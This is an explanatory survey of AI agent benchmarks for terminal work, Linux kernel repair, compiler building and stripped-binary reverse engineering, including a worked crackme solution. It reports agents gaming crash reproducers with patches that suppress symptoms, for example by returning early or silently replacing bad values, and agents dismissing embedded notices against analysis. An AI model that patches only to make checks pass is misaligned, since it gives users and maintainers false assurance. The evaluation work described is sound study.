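Benchmark writers have a reason to make tasks hard, since agents soon learn to solve easy ones. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), Chu, Hu and colleagues argue that this has led Terminal-Bench away from what developers actually do in a terminal. They make the same objection to LongCLI-Bench (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary benchmark of long programming jobs. The tasks in *TerminalWorld* come from recordings of terminal sessions that people upload to asciinema, a public website.

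Chu and colleagues collected 80,870 recordings. They kept 9,492 after removing, among others, those that were trivial, revealed private information or used full-screen programs such as text editors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each remaining recording into a reference solution and an instruction that gives the goal but not the commands. An agent then tried to build a container in which each reference solution would run, and succeeded for 5,035 recordings.

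The agent also wrote the tests, which had to accept the complete reference solution, reject an unchanged container, and reject solutions with some of the steps missing. This filtering left 1,530 tasks. Three of the researchers compared a sample of 150 with the original recordings and judged about nine in ten faithful. For the main experiment, the team selected 200 tasks and checked them by hand.

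Eight models attempted these 200 tasks in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 62.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 scored lowest, at 49%. Attempts were much shorter than on the newest Terminal-Bench, averaging between three and nine and a half minutes depending on the model. An attempt by Opus 4.7 cost about 32 cents. An attempt by Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $14, again assuming five attempts per task.

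Agents often failed because they didn't look for the right tool. In one task, an agent had to produce a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It spent 56 rounds assembling the file's binary structure by hand, although the container already had two programs for the job. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that the reference solution relied on. The encryption task in Terminal-Bench is easier in this respect, because the agent knows which program it must learn.

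However, the verifiers don't require the original tools. In successful attempts, the median overlap between the agent's set of commands and the reference solution's was only 21.4%. One reference solution used an old command to create device files before it could reach the partitions of a disk image. Agents changed the same image with the usual partitioning and mounting tools, and the verifier accepted the result.

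Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench scores poorly predict performance on their own benchmark, TerminalWorld. Across eight models, the correlation between TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. But the two sets of scores weren't obtained under the same conditions, because the Terminal-Bench scores were ones that companies had reported. GPT-5.5 had the highest Terminal-Bench score of the eight, running in Codex at a very high effort setting. It had one of the lower TerminalWorld scores, but there it ran in Terminus 2 at medium effort.

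Leaving out GPT-5.5 raises the correlation to 0.57. Also leaving out MiniMax M2.7, which came last on both tests, brings it back down to 0.18. The correlation depends too much on one or two models to support a conclusion in either direction. With only eight models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The tasks themselves are better evidence that the two benchmarks differ. The reference solutions in TerminalWorld use 1,280 different commands, and 91% don't appear in the 241 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0. Some of that difference is due to size, since TerminalWorld has six times as many tasks. But it also has many tasks in areas that Terminal-Bench barely covered, such as managing groups of containers and cloud servers. The comparison doesn't include Terminal-Bench 3.0, which added more kinds of work.

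The recordings can't be taken as everyday work, though. People mostly upload planned demonstrations, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, and few would publish a long search for a typing error. The researchers excluded about 27% of the recordings because they used full-screen or graphical programs, including the editors in which many developers spend much of their day. They also favoured longer and more specialised tasks when they chose the 200. Their evidence supports the claim that hand-written tasks leave out a lot of terminal work, but it doesn't show that TerminalWorld is a fair sample of that work.

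TerminalWorld can also help to separate the number of commands a task needs from the time it takes. When the reference solution had more than 20 commands, models succeeded in only 25% to 41% of attempts, however long the recording was. Among these tasks, they did worst on the ones a person had finished in under a minute. When the solution had five commands or fewer, they succeeded in 51% of attempts even if the recording lasted over three minutes. These times aren't comparable with METR's, because a person giving a demonstration already knows the answer. But the results suggest that an agent's difficulty depends more on how many steps it has to get right than on how long the computer takes to carry them out. For example, a successful Linux kernel build takes a long time, but most of that time is spent waiting.

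## Can agents build and repair the Linux kernel?

Agents can usually stop the Linux kernel from crashing if they have a program that triggers the crash. They are much worse at finding the fix that the kernel's developers chose. On Live-kBench, a repair benchmark built by Huang and colleagues, the best model stopped 74% of crashes on its first attempt, but its fix matched the developers' for only about 20% of the bugs. The share of good repairs is probably between those figures, but nobody has measured it.

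### Why kernel repairs are hard to test

The kernel is slow to compile and boot, and there are few tests for checking a repair. An ordinary application usually comes with a test suite, but for a kernel bug the only test is often the program that triggered the crash. The rules that correct kernel code must follow, such as the order in which it takes locks, are mostly conventions among developers. *SoK* calls the lack of tests for these rules the deepest difference between kernel repair and application repair.

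Concurrency makes even that one test unreliable. Different parts of the kernel run at the same time on different processors, and some bugs appear only when their steps happen in a particular order. If a faulty kernel crashes in one run out of ten, it will still complete five runs in a row without crashing 59% of the time, and 25 runs 7% of the time. *SoK* examined 6,946 fixed kernel bugs, and 44.7% of the concurrency bugs had no program that reproduced them and could serve as a test, compared with 22.4% of the others.

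Bai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, traced the fixes for 4,986 bugs from the same collection to find out how far the fault usually lies from the crash. Developers fixed only 3.1% in the function that crashed, and another 77.5% elsewhere in the same file. In one case, the warning came from kcov, a facility that records which kernel code has run, but the fault was in the code for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless cards. The NFC code sometimes stopped work without turning off kcov's recording. A one-line change to the NFC code fixed it.

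### One repair from crash to rerun

Most of the bugs in these benchmarks come from syzbot, a Google service that runs huge numbers of machine-generated programs on Linux kernels and publishes the crashes. For an invented example, take a bug in the driver for the cinema's ticket printer. (A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a device.) The crash report, much shortened, might look like this:

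```
BUG: KASAN: slab-use-after-free in print_next
Call trace:
  print_next
  process_one_work
Freed by:
  kfree
  printer_disconnect
```

KASAN is a memory checker that developers can build into a test kernel. Here it has caught `print_next` reading memory that `printer_disconnect` had already released. The agent also gets a reproducer, a small program that connects a simulated printer, sends it a long job and unplugs it. The agent searches the kernel source for the second function and finds this:

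```c
void printer_disconnect(struct printer *p) {
    kfree(p->queue);             /* release the ticket queue */
    cancel_work_sync(&p->job);   /* stop the print job */
}
```

The function releases the queue before it stops the job that uses the queue. If the job runs between those two lines, it reads memory that may now belong to something else. The agent writes a patch that swaps the lines, then rebuilds the kernel, boots it and runs the reproducer again. If the kernel still crashes, the agent uses the new report to revise the patch. The verifier counts the crash as resolved once the kernel gets through enough runs without crashing.

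### From kGym to Live-kBench

Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated this cycle in *KGYM*. Their platform, kGym, compiles kernels and runs reproducers on many virtual machines in parallel. Their benchmark, kBenchSyz, contains 279 syzbot bugs. For each bug, they checked that the reproducer crashed the kernel just before the developers' fix but not after it. A patch succeeded if the reproducer ran on the patched kernel for 10 minutes without a crash.

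The researchers gave each model a prompt containing a crash report and source files and asked for a patch. The best result was two of 279 bugs fixed (0.72%), which rose to 15 (5.38%) when they showed the models the faulty files.

Several of the same people then built Live-kBench. Every week, a program collects new bugs from syzbot, tries up to five times to reproduce each crash, and adds the bugs it can reproduce to the benchmark. The first release has 534 bugs, all reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

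Its companion, kEnv, gives the agent a container with the right version of the kernel source, the crash report, the reproducer and a `run_kernel` command. The command sends the agent's changes to remote machines, which compile the kernel and run the reproducer five times. The agent then learns whether the code failed to compile, the crash happened again (with a new report), or the crash is gone. Any agent that can use a shell can work in kEnv, so researchers can compare agents without building a separate test system for each.

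Huang and colleagues first compared three agent harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They resolved between 72% and 75% of crashes per attempt and matched the developers' patch about 15% of the time. The choice of harness mattered far less than it did on Terminal-Bench 2.1, perhaps because these runs had no spending limit.

The researchers then compared models in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of $5.60 per bug. The 74% and 20% figures come from a single run with Claude Opus 4.5, while the Gemini figures are averages of three runs.

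| Model | Crashes resolved | Patches equivalent to the developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% |

The bugs and checks differ from those of 2024, so we can't tell exactly how much agents have improved, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large rise from under 1%. The models in the table date from late 2025, and the project's page, DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), has no newer scores.

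### Plausible and equivalent patches

A patch that stops the crash is plausible but may be wrong. In the printer example, an agent could delete the `kfree` line. The reproducer would no longer crash the kernel, because nothing would release the queue. But the kernel would lose a little memory every time someone unplugged the printer, and a machine that ran for months could run out.

If the developers had swapped the two lines, an agent that also swapped them would have produced an equivalent patch. Another agent might count how many parts of the driver were using the queue and release it when the last one finished. That could be a good repair, but Huang and colleagues wouldn't count it as equivalent because they require the same structure and logic and allow differences only in details such as variable names.

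They therefore treat the share of equivalent patches as a lower limit on good repairs and the share of resolved crashes as an upper limit. For Opus 4.5, these limits are 20% and 74%. Neither is exact. The lower limit depends on Gemini 3 Flash, which decides whether each patch is equivalent by voting nine times. On 79 patches that people had already assessed, it matched their judgment on 71, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected five. The upper limit can be too low because the reproducer sometimes triggers a second, older bug after a correct repair.

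The measured success rate also depends on how many times each patch is tested. For the final score, the researchers run the reproducer 25 times on each patched kernel. Across 5,340 patches, the last 20 runs exposed 285 crashes that had not appeared in the first five, which lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. The researchers estimate that another 25 runs would lower it by two or three more.

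To see what feedback contributes, they also ran mini-SWE-agent and Gemini 3 Pro without `run_kernel`. The agent resolved 58% of crashes without it and 75% with it, but the share of equivalent patches hardly changed (15.0% and 15.3%). Some of the extra patches may be good repairs of a different design, but many probably aren't, because the feedback rewards anything that stops the crash. Common shortcuts included returning from a function before the failing check and silently replacing a bad value with a valid one.

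Feedback was also slow. A patch that compiled took an average of 20 minutes to test, even though kEnv reuses parts of the kernel that it has already compiled. Agents spent about 33 minutes per attempt waiting for kernels and under five minutes waiting for the model.

More attempts improve both measures. With ten attempts per bug, Gemini 3 Pro stopped about 90% of crashes and produced at least one equivalent patch for about 30% of bugs. However, a developer can't use the reproducer to determine which of the ten attempts is a good repair.

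### Do agents remember the published fixes?

Syzbot's bugs and their fixes are public, so contamination is a risk. Huang and colleagues tested for it by comparing the 218 bugs that developers had fixed by the end of January 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's training cutoff, with the 316 fixed later. In ten attempts, the agent produced an equivalent patch for 33.0% of the bugs fixed by the cutoff and 26.3% of those fixed afterward. The paper's summary reports this gap of 6.8 percentage points as an advantage of "up to 25%", which is a relative figure.

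Remembered fixes would produce such a gap, but chance could too. The percentages correspond to 72 of the older bugs and 83 of the newer ones. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +15 points, so the data are compatible with no gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same cutoff, also did better on the older bugs, scoring 13.3% on them and 11.3% on the newer ones. This is only weak confirmation, because both models were tested on the same bugs and would both benefit if the older ones happened to be easier.

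The researchers looked for such a difference and found little. The developers' patches were similar in size in both groups, and most of the older bugs came from parts of the kernel that also appeared in the newer group. However, their selection method could have put harder bugs in the newer group. Since the collection starts with bugs reported in April 2024, every bug in the older group took at most ten months to fix, while some in the newer group could have taken twice as long. The effect is probably small, because half of all the bugs were fixed within 11 days.

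A model may also know older kernel code better without remembering any particular fix, because the kernel changes quickly and code written after the cutoff may use functions the model has never seen. Unfamiliarity with newer code would be a real weakness in the agent, unlike remembered fixes, which would be a fault in the test.

If the published cutoff is right, memorization can't explain most of the successes, because the developers' fixes for those 83 newer bugs didn't exist when Google collected the training data.

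### Harder bugs and human reviewers

Newer models did much worse in a test on harder bugs. *SoK* selected 80 crashes for which the developers' first patch had needed revision. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's patch removed the same underlying fault, and two of the researchers settled disagreements. This standard is looser than Live-kBench's because a patch with a different design could pass. An agent using Claude Fable 5 fixed three of the 80, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 agent fixed four. CrashFixer, a system designed for kernel repair, fixed the most, with five (6%).

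These agents couldn't compile their patches or run the reproducer, so 6% is probably an underestimate of what they could do even on bugs this hard. Fable 5 also partially fixed another 19 bugs.

Results on both benchmarks suggest that finding the right file is easier than writing the fix. In the test on 80 bugs, models told which files to change fixed none of the bugs. On Live-kBench, the same hint raised mini-SWE-agent's share of equivalent patches only from 15.3% to 17.2%. It also lowered the share of crashes resolved from 75% to 69%, perhaps because the agent had fewer places to suppress the symptom.

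Live-kBench includes only bugs that have a reproducer, and more than a quarter of the 6,946 fixed bugs had none. *SoK* estimates that only 34% had everything current repair agents tend to rely on: a reproducer in C, a fix of at most 50 lines in a single file, and a patch that needed no revision.

Real patches also have to satisfy the maintainers of the code they change. Bai and Zhang analysed 1,600 cases in which a developer replaced one version of a patch with another. Reviewers had questioned the earlier version's correctness in 42% of cases, the message explaining the change in 40%, and the interface design in 37%. Running the reproducer would not reveal any of these complaints. One bug in HFS+, an Apple file system, took five versions, 32 review messages and more than three years to fix, even though the final patch only set two missing values.

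Bai and Zhang tried giving agents some of this history. Their system, PatchAdvisor, finds similar past bugs and uses a small trained model to predict what reviewers will object to. On six recent bugs, a coding agent using Claude fixed one without help, four when given the past bugs, and five when also given advice from the best trained model. But with a second model as the adviser, the agent fixed four bugs before that model was trained and three after, and six bugs are too few to rank the methods. The fixes were already public, and only an instruction in the prompt kept the agent from looking them up.

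### A compiler that can build Linux

In Carlini's $20,000 compiler test, described earlier, the 16 agents spent two weeks without internet access writing a compiler that builds the kernel. They did not modify the kernel's source.

The kernel was hard to divide among a team of agents. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test or small program to compile. But the kernel was one huge job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the established compiler for Linux. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the script could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the fault. Different agents could then work on different files.

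The finished compiler also relied on existing tools for some of the work. On PCs, Linux starts booting in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this stage instead. This isn't necessary on ARM or RISC-V processors. The agents had also started on an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished binary, but both were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

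The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it couldn't build every project. Even with all optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini himself considers the code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality.

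Whenever their compiler got something wrong, the agents could compare it with one that got it right, an advantage they lack in kernel repair. The model had probably also learned a lot about compilers from open-source code in its training data. The result is good evidence that agents can complete a very large job when they have a reliable reference to check against, but weaker evidence about whether they can diagnose an unfamiliar crash.

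### Updating drivers

Driver updates are another task in which the agent starts with a good idea of the answer. Linux developers can change the kernel's internal functions at any time, and every driver that uses a changed function has to change too. For example, drivers that called `ida_simple_get` to obtain an unused number now have to call `ida_alloc`, which takes fewer arguments. A company that maintains its own driver outside the official source has to make these updates itself.

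*LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark of 235 such cases. The paper's system, AutoDriver, finds the affected code, writes a patch and tries to compile it. If that fails, it gives the compiler's error messages back to the model and tries again. Most of the successful patches compiled within five rounds.

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 56.4% of 55 cases compiled, but its results section gives 50 of 113 (44%) with a DeepSeek model and 25 (22%) with ChatGPT. Single-file updates succeeded most often, while updates that removed old functions across several files compiled less than 40% of the time. Even these figures may be too favourable, because where the developers' real patch is available, AutoDriver compares its own attempt with it before compiling and rejects attempts that differ too much. It wouldn't have this help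 with a new kernel change.

Compiling is also weak evidence that a driver works. Kharlamova and colleagues report that the compiled drivers could start and unload correctly in QEMU, but the tests used no physical devices, so a printer driver could pass without printing a ticket.

Older tools already do well at backporting, a related job in which developers carry a finished fix into earlier versions of the kernel. The tool only has to adapt the fix to slightly different code. *SoK* reports that FixMorph, which derives a rule from the original patch, correctly transferred 75% of 350 patches.

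## Can agents work out what a stripped binary does?

An agent given a stripped binary can't read the source code, as it could when repairing the Linux kernel. The best agents can now work out what most such programs do, even when the source was 17,000 lines long. On SRE-Bench, a test with unusually large programs, GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded in 88% of its attempts, though in a setting that customers can't use. Most of the other models tested under ordinary conditions failed on most of the binaries.

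The skill matters because people who attack or defend software often don't have its source code. Spence and colleagues point out that 46.5% of the flaws in an official US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities are in software from vendors that don't publish their code.

### Cracking a password checker

Suppose the cinema's ticket machine has a service menu that staff open with a four-letter code. The agent gets the stripped program and has to find the four letters.

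It starts by identifying the file. The command `file` reports a 64-bit Linux program for ordinary PC processors, so the agent knows which instructions to expect and that it can run the program in its container. Next, `strings` lists the readable text:

```
Staff code:
Wrong code
Service menu
uhho
```

The last line isn't a message, so it could be the code. The agent runs the program, types `uhho` and gets "Wrong code". It then disassembles the program and looks for the instructions that print this message. Just before them it finds a loop (the comments on the right are explanations, not part of the file):

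```
movzx  eax, BYTE PTR [rdi+rcx]   ; take the next letter typed
add    eax, 3                    ; add 3
movzx  edx, BYTE PTR [rsi+rcx]   ; take the next letter of "uhho"
cmp    eax, edx                  ; compare the two
jne    0x11c4                    ; if they differ, "Wrong code"
```

Computers store letters as numbers in alphabetical order, so adding 3 to *a* gives *d*. The agent suspects that `uhho` is the code with every letter moved three places forward. Moving them back gives `reel`. The agent runs the program again, types `reel`, and the service menu opens. If it had misread the direction of the shift, it would have tried `xkkr`, and the test run would have exposed the mistake.

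Some tasks require more than finding one accepted code. If each employee's code depended on their name, the agent would have to write a key generator, a program that computes the right code for any name.

### CrackMeBench: small programs, five minutes

Reverse engineers call such exercises crackmes. For *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) generated 12 of them in C, Rust and Go, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code. The easiest contains its password as plain text. Others scramble the password, surround the check with misleading branches or decrypt it only when the program runs. Three require a key generator, which the verifier tests on usernames the agent hasn't seen.

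The agent gets five minutes and a shell with the usual analysis tools, but no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 solved five. GPT-5.5 took under two minutes per task on average, at a cost of about 86 cents.

David and Gervais report these figures as pass@3, by which they mean a single run with up to three submissions rather than the usual three independent runs. The first answer an agent submitted was always right, so runs failed only when the agent submitted nothing. Some agents had found the check but kept exploring until time ran out, so the scores depend on speed as well as skill, and a longer limit might have narrowed the gaps between the models.

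The researchers also tested the agents on eight crackmes from a public website. These programs are mostly larger and less tidy, and the agents did worse on them, even though the solutions may be in the models' training data. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. On the simplest of the eight, Kimi K2 ran 72 commands and used a million tokens without submitting anything.

Two similar benchmarks also use small programs, according to Spence and colleagues. AgentRE-Bench has 13 programs, averaging about 64 lines. CREBench has 48 cryptography programs averaging 526 lines, but 39 of them are lightly modified open-source projects that a model might recognise.

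### Why SRE-Bench uses new programs

Spence and colleagues had experts write 19 programs from scratch so that they would be large and unfamiliar. The writing took more than 5,000 hours, and the programs average 16,900 lines of code. The team keeps them private and runs the tests itself for anyone who wants a model evaluated.

Every program comes with six graded tasks. For each of the four file compressors, the agent must write a decompressor that restores six archives exactly. In each of the four games, it must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. Four network programs use a secret protocol, and the agent must write a client that completes every stage of it. Four more programs imitate malware without doing real harm, and the agent must write a tool that removes six kinds of damage and leaves the user's own files alone. The last three are firmware for an invented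 chip, and the agent must gain more and more control of the device.

The team compiled each of the 16 Linux programs in 16 ways, eight of them with anti-analysis protection, and each of the three firmware programs in two ways. This produced 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks, but from only 19 programs. If a program happens to suit a model, most of its versions will too, so the results are less certain than they would be with 262 separate programs.

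Before the real tests, the team had agents look for shortcuts. An early version of one program still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for it. The team removed the name and added a check that stops the build if there is a similar leak.

Spence and colleagues also tested whether cheaper programs would have done the job. They gave two models the same compression task with three different programs, each in eight unprotected builds:

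| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol: solved, cost per build | GPT-5.5: solved, cost per build |
|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8, $0.90 | 8 of 8, $1.60 |
| Public compressor with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8, $2.19 | 8 of 8, $2.78 |
| New, full size | 7 of 8, $31.45 | 3 of 8, $24.37 |

A program clearly isn't hard just because it is new. The researchers conclude that the models recognised the public compressor and so avoided most of the analysis. That is likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The full-size program may also be harder to analyse, because it combines several compression methods with error correction and constants it computes while running. A fairer comparison would need a public program of the same complexity.

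### Results under ordinary conditions

In the public-facing setting, eight models worked in the same simple harness with their makers' cyber safeguards on. Each run could last up to 500 steps or six hours. Some runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused for safety reasons or ran out of context (the amount of text it can take in at once). Spence and colleagues exclude these runs from their percentages. The last column below counts them as failures, as does the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026).

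| Model | Binaries graded | Mean score (of 6) | Fully solved, of graded | Fully solved, of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
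| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5, which solved 11 of 12 tasks on CrackMeBench, fully solved only 10 of 262 binaries here.

The choice of percentage matters most for Astra, which produced no gradable result on any game or firmware binary. Its 82.3% and Sol's 31.5% therefore describe different sets of binaries. The games were hard for every model, and Vals AI lists none that Sol fully solved. Comparing the two models on the other three kinds of program is fairer. With Astra's refusals counted as failures, it solved 149 of those 192 binaries, and Sol solved about 75. Astra was also cheaper, at $13.50 per binary against $42.50 for Sol. But its refusals make it of little use to an analyst who needs to understand a game.

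### The internal runs

The highest figures come from a separate setting in which the models ran in their makers' own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, without cyber safeguards or a budget limit. Each model had four attempts at each of the 262 binaries at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
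| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

Astra's 99.2% here isn't comparable with Sol's 31.5% in the public setting, because the harness, safeguards, budget, number of attempts and treatment of refusals differ as well as the model. Sol's own results give some idea of how much these conditions matter. It solved 30.5% of all the binaries in the public setting and 55.8% per attempt in the internal one. Nobody varied the conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which made the difference. Outsiders can't repeat the internal runs, and several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

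Reasoning effort has a large effect in the internal setting. Sol solved 5.8% of binaries per attempt at medium effort, about a tenth of its rate at maximum effort. Astra solved 72.2% at medium effort and wrote a seventh as much text as Sol did at maximum effort.

Mythos 5.1 averaged 54%, but its results varied widely by type of program. It solved at least 97% of the network and compression binaries in every language and at most 16% of the games and malware. Some of the malware failures came from unclear instructions. When the testers added one sentence about how they would grade the cleanup, Opus 5.5's pass@1 across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

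### Finding an answer and knowing it is right

At least one of Astra's four attempts was fully correct for 260 of the 262 binaries, but identifying the correct one required the private verifier. An analyst who chose one of the four at random would be right 88% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

For 191 binaries, all four attempts succeeded, so it didn't matter which one was chosen. Another 69 had both right and wrong attempts. Of these, 33 had three right, 23 had two and 13 had one.

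One could trust an answer that at least two attempts agree on. If wrong attempts never agreed, this rule would give the correct answer for 191 + 33 + 23 = 247 binaries, or 94%. But it wouldn't help with the 13 that only one attempt solved, and attempts might well share a mistake. The answers are also hard to compare, because two cleanup tools with different code can do the same thing.

How much this matters depends on the job. An analyst can usually tell that a decompressor works because the files open, but there may be no visible sign that a malware cleanup tool has missed something. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether Astra could choose the best of its own attempts.

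### What protection does

Companies protect programs to keep competitors from copying them, and malware authors do it to delay analysts. A simple protection looks for a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, and quits if it finds one. An analyst can remove that check, but many of the 44 protections in SRE-Bench are harder to remove. For example, a program may compute its decryption key partly from signs of a debugger. If one is present, the key comes out wrong and the program fails, but the analyst has no separate check to delete. Other protections decrypt small pieces of the program only as needed, so a snapshot of memory never contains all of it.

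Spence and colleagues compared protected and unprotected versions of the same optimised, stripped builds in the public setting. With protection, Sol's mean score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32, while Astra's fell by only 0.10. Every other model scored 0.33 or less on the protected versions.

Fable 5.1 ranks below Sol overall largely because of its results on protected builds. It scored higher than Sol on unprotected builds, but its score of 5.33 excludes binaries it refused to analyse, so it may not be better at analysing that kind.

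Even when protection doesn't stop an agent, it makes the work more expensive. Each point cost Astra 1.5 times as much on a protected binary as on an unprotected one. The factor was 3.4 for Sol and between 9 and 35 for weaker models that scored at all.

In the internal setting, which had no budget limit, protection had less effect. Sol fully solved 64% of unprotected binaries per attempt and 44% to 50% of protected ones, depending on the type of protection. Mythos 5.1 solved 54% and 50% to 53%, respectively. These figures count full solutions rather than mean scores, so the results from the two settings aren't exactly comparable. They still suggest that protection often delays an agent rather than stopping it. Its designers claim no more than that, since the processor must eventually receive the real instructions.

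The team also tried using hidden notices in the programs to ask AI agents not to reverse-engineer them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 quickly dismissed these notices as irrelevant. In one version, a notice even helped agents find the protected code.

### Do agents depend on names?

Removing symbols, including function names, from unprotected binaries lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%. Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and Astra's score did not measurably drop. Compiler optimisation and the way a program is linked to its libraries, two classic obstacles for human analysts, hardly affected the four strongest models, but optimisation lowered the weaker models' scores by 17% to 41%.

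Spence and colleagues infer that current agents rely more on names than on reasoning about instructions. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the project, goes further in a summary of the first five models' results. It takes the agents' insensitivity to optimisation and linking as a sign that they match patterns instead of understanding the program.

The inference about names fits the weaker models but not Astra, which did equally well without them. Even where scores drop without names, the drop shows only that names help, as they also help people.

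The argument from optimisation seems, if anything, to support the opposite conclusion. Optimisation changes the instructions but not what they compute, as when the compiler turned the cinema program's `if` into arithmetic. Rearranging the instructions should therefore hinder an agent that merely recognises familiar sequences, but not one that follows the computation. A third possibility is that the decompiler undoes much of the optimisation before the agent reads the code.

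*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a February 2026 workshop study by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, tested agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 hacking competitions, with up to three attempts at each. With a decompiler, Claude Code solved 15 and Codex solved 14. Without one, Claude Code solved 17 and Codex again solved 14. These agents could evidently work from the raw instructions, at least in small programs, so the decompiler probably isn't the whole explanation.

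A direct test would be to give functions misleading names and check whether agents believe them. SRE-Bench's protections include misleading text, but always combined with others, so its effect can't be measured separately.

### Wrong turns

Nishizaka and colleagues also read the logs of the failed attempts, including those of a third agent, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 19 of the 24 puzzles. In one puzzle, the password check followed a known cipher but contained numbers typical of other ciphers. In several attempts, the agent identified the wrong cipher from these numbers and pursued it. This is better evidence of pattern-matching than the optimisation results, though it comes from a single puzzle.

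In another puzzle, the decompiler's output made it look as if the program checked the password with a function that was actually a decoy and never ran. Several agents worked out the password this function would have accepted and, when it failed, tried to explain the failure away. Claude Code failed the puzzle with the decompiler and solved it in 11 minutes without it. The difference may have been luck, but the puzzle shows why David and Gervais instruct agents to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis.

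Agents also stuck to bad plans. They often tried to analyze tangled code with symbolic execution, a standard technique that explores the paths a program could take, and some continued even after the number of paths became unmanageable. In long sessions, agents lost track of what they had found earlier.

Agents easily solved some of the puzzles that most human teams did not. Only 2.1% of teams in the original competition had solved one called pipe-dream, but all three agents solved it in about half an hour or less. Codex failed to solve a different puzzle that 36% of teams had solved. Competition teams have limited time and many puzzles to choose from, so these rates are only a rough guide to difficulty.

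*Reveree* divides the work into eight stages to locate failures more systematically. In the staff-code example, running `file` would be the first stage. Later stages include noticing the loop that adds 3, stating what a valid code must satisfy, and writing a script that shifts the letters back. Simple rules detect the stages that are visible in the agent's commands. For the other stages, a language model that doesn't know the outcome judges the agent's understanding.

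In tests of nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 competition puzzles, agents usually extracted the program's structure, but on hard puzzles they got stuck trying to understand it. A larger budget or more reasoning effort turned few failed attempts into successes. Agents that succeeded typically moved on from analysing the binary to building a solver, while those that failed tended to analyse it again.

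This seems to conflict with SRE-Bench, where more effort raised Sol's success rate almost tenfold. The results may differ because a competition puzzle often depends on a single insight, while a 17,000-line program contains a lot of ordinary code that an agent can work through with more effort. The models and harnesses were also different.

*Reveree* also tested for memorisation by giving models a puzzle's description without the program. The models could reproduce some of the secret answers from picoCTF, a popular competition for students, but almost none from the other collection. When the researchers renamed or reworded puzzles that agents had solved, the agents still solved most of them, so memorisation doesn't account for most of the successes.

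### Agents compared with human analysts

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared nine models with people who had analysed the same two small programs in an earlier study. One program used a custom network protocol and the other managed encrypted files. The agents could read the code through IDA Pro, a professional analysis tool, but neither they nor the people could run it. Each agent wrote a report after every attempt, and GPT-5.1 checked it for seven points that a good analyst should have understood.

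The human standard was the top ten of 48 participants on each program, ranked by points per minute. To match them, an agent had to pass a non-inferiority test. An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference, and with only five runs per model it could easily miss one. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the agent is worse by at least a chosen margin, here one point:

$$\mu_{\text{agent}} - \mu_{\text{human}} \le -1,$$

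where each *μ* is a mean score. The agent passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption.

Of the nine models, only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0 points, compared with 6.7 and 5.5 for the top ten people. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

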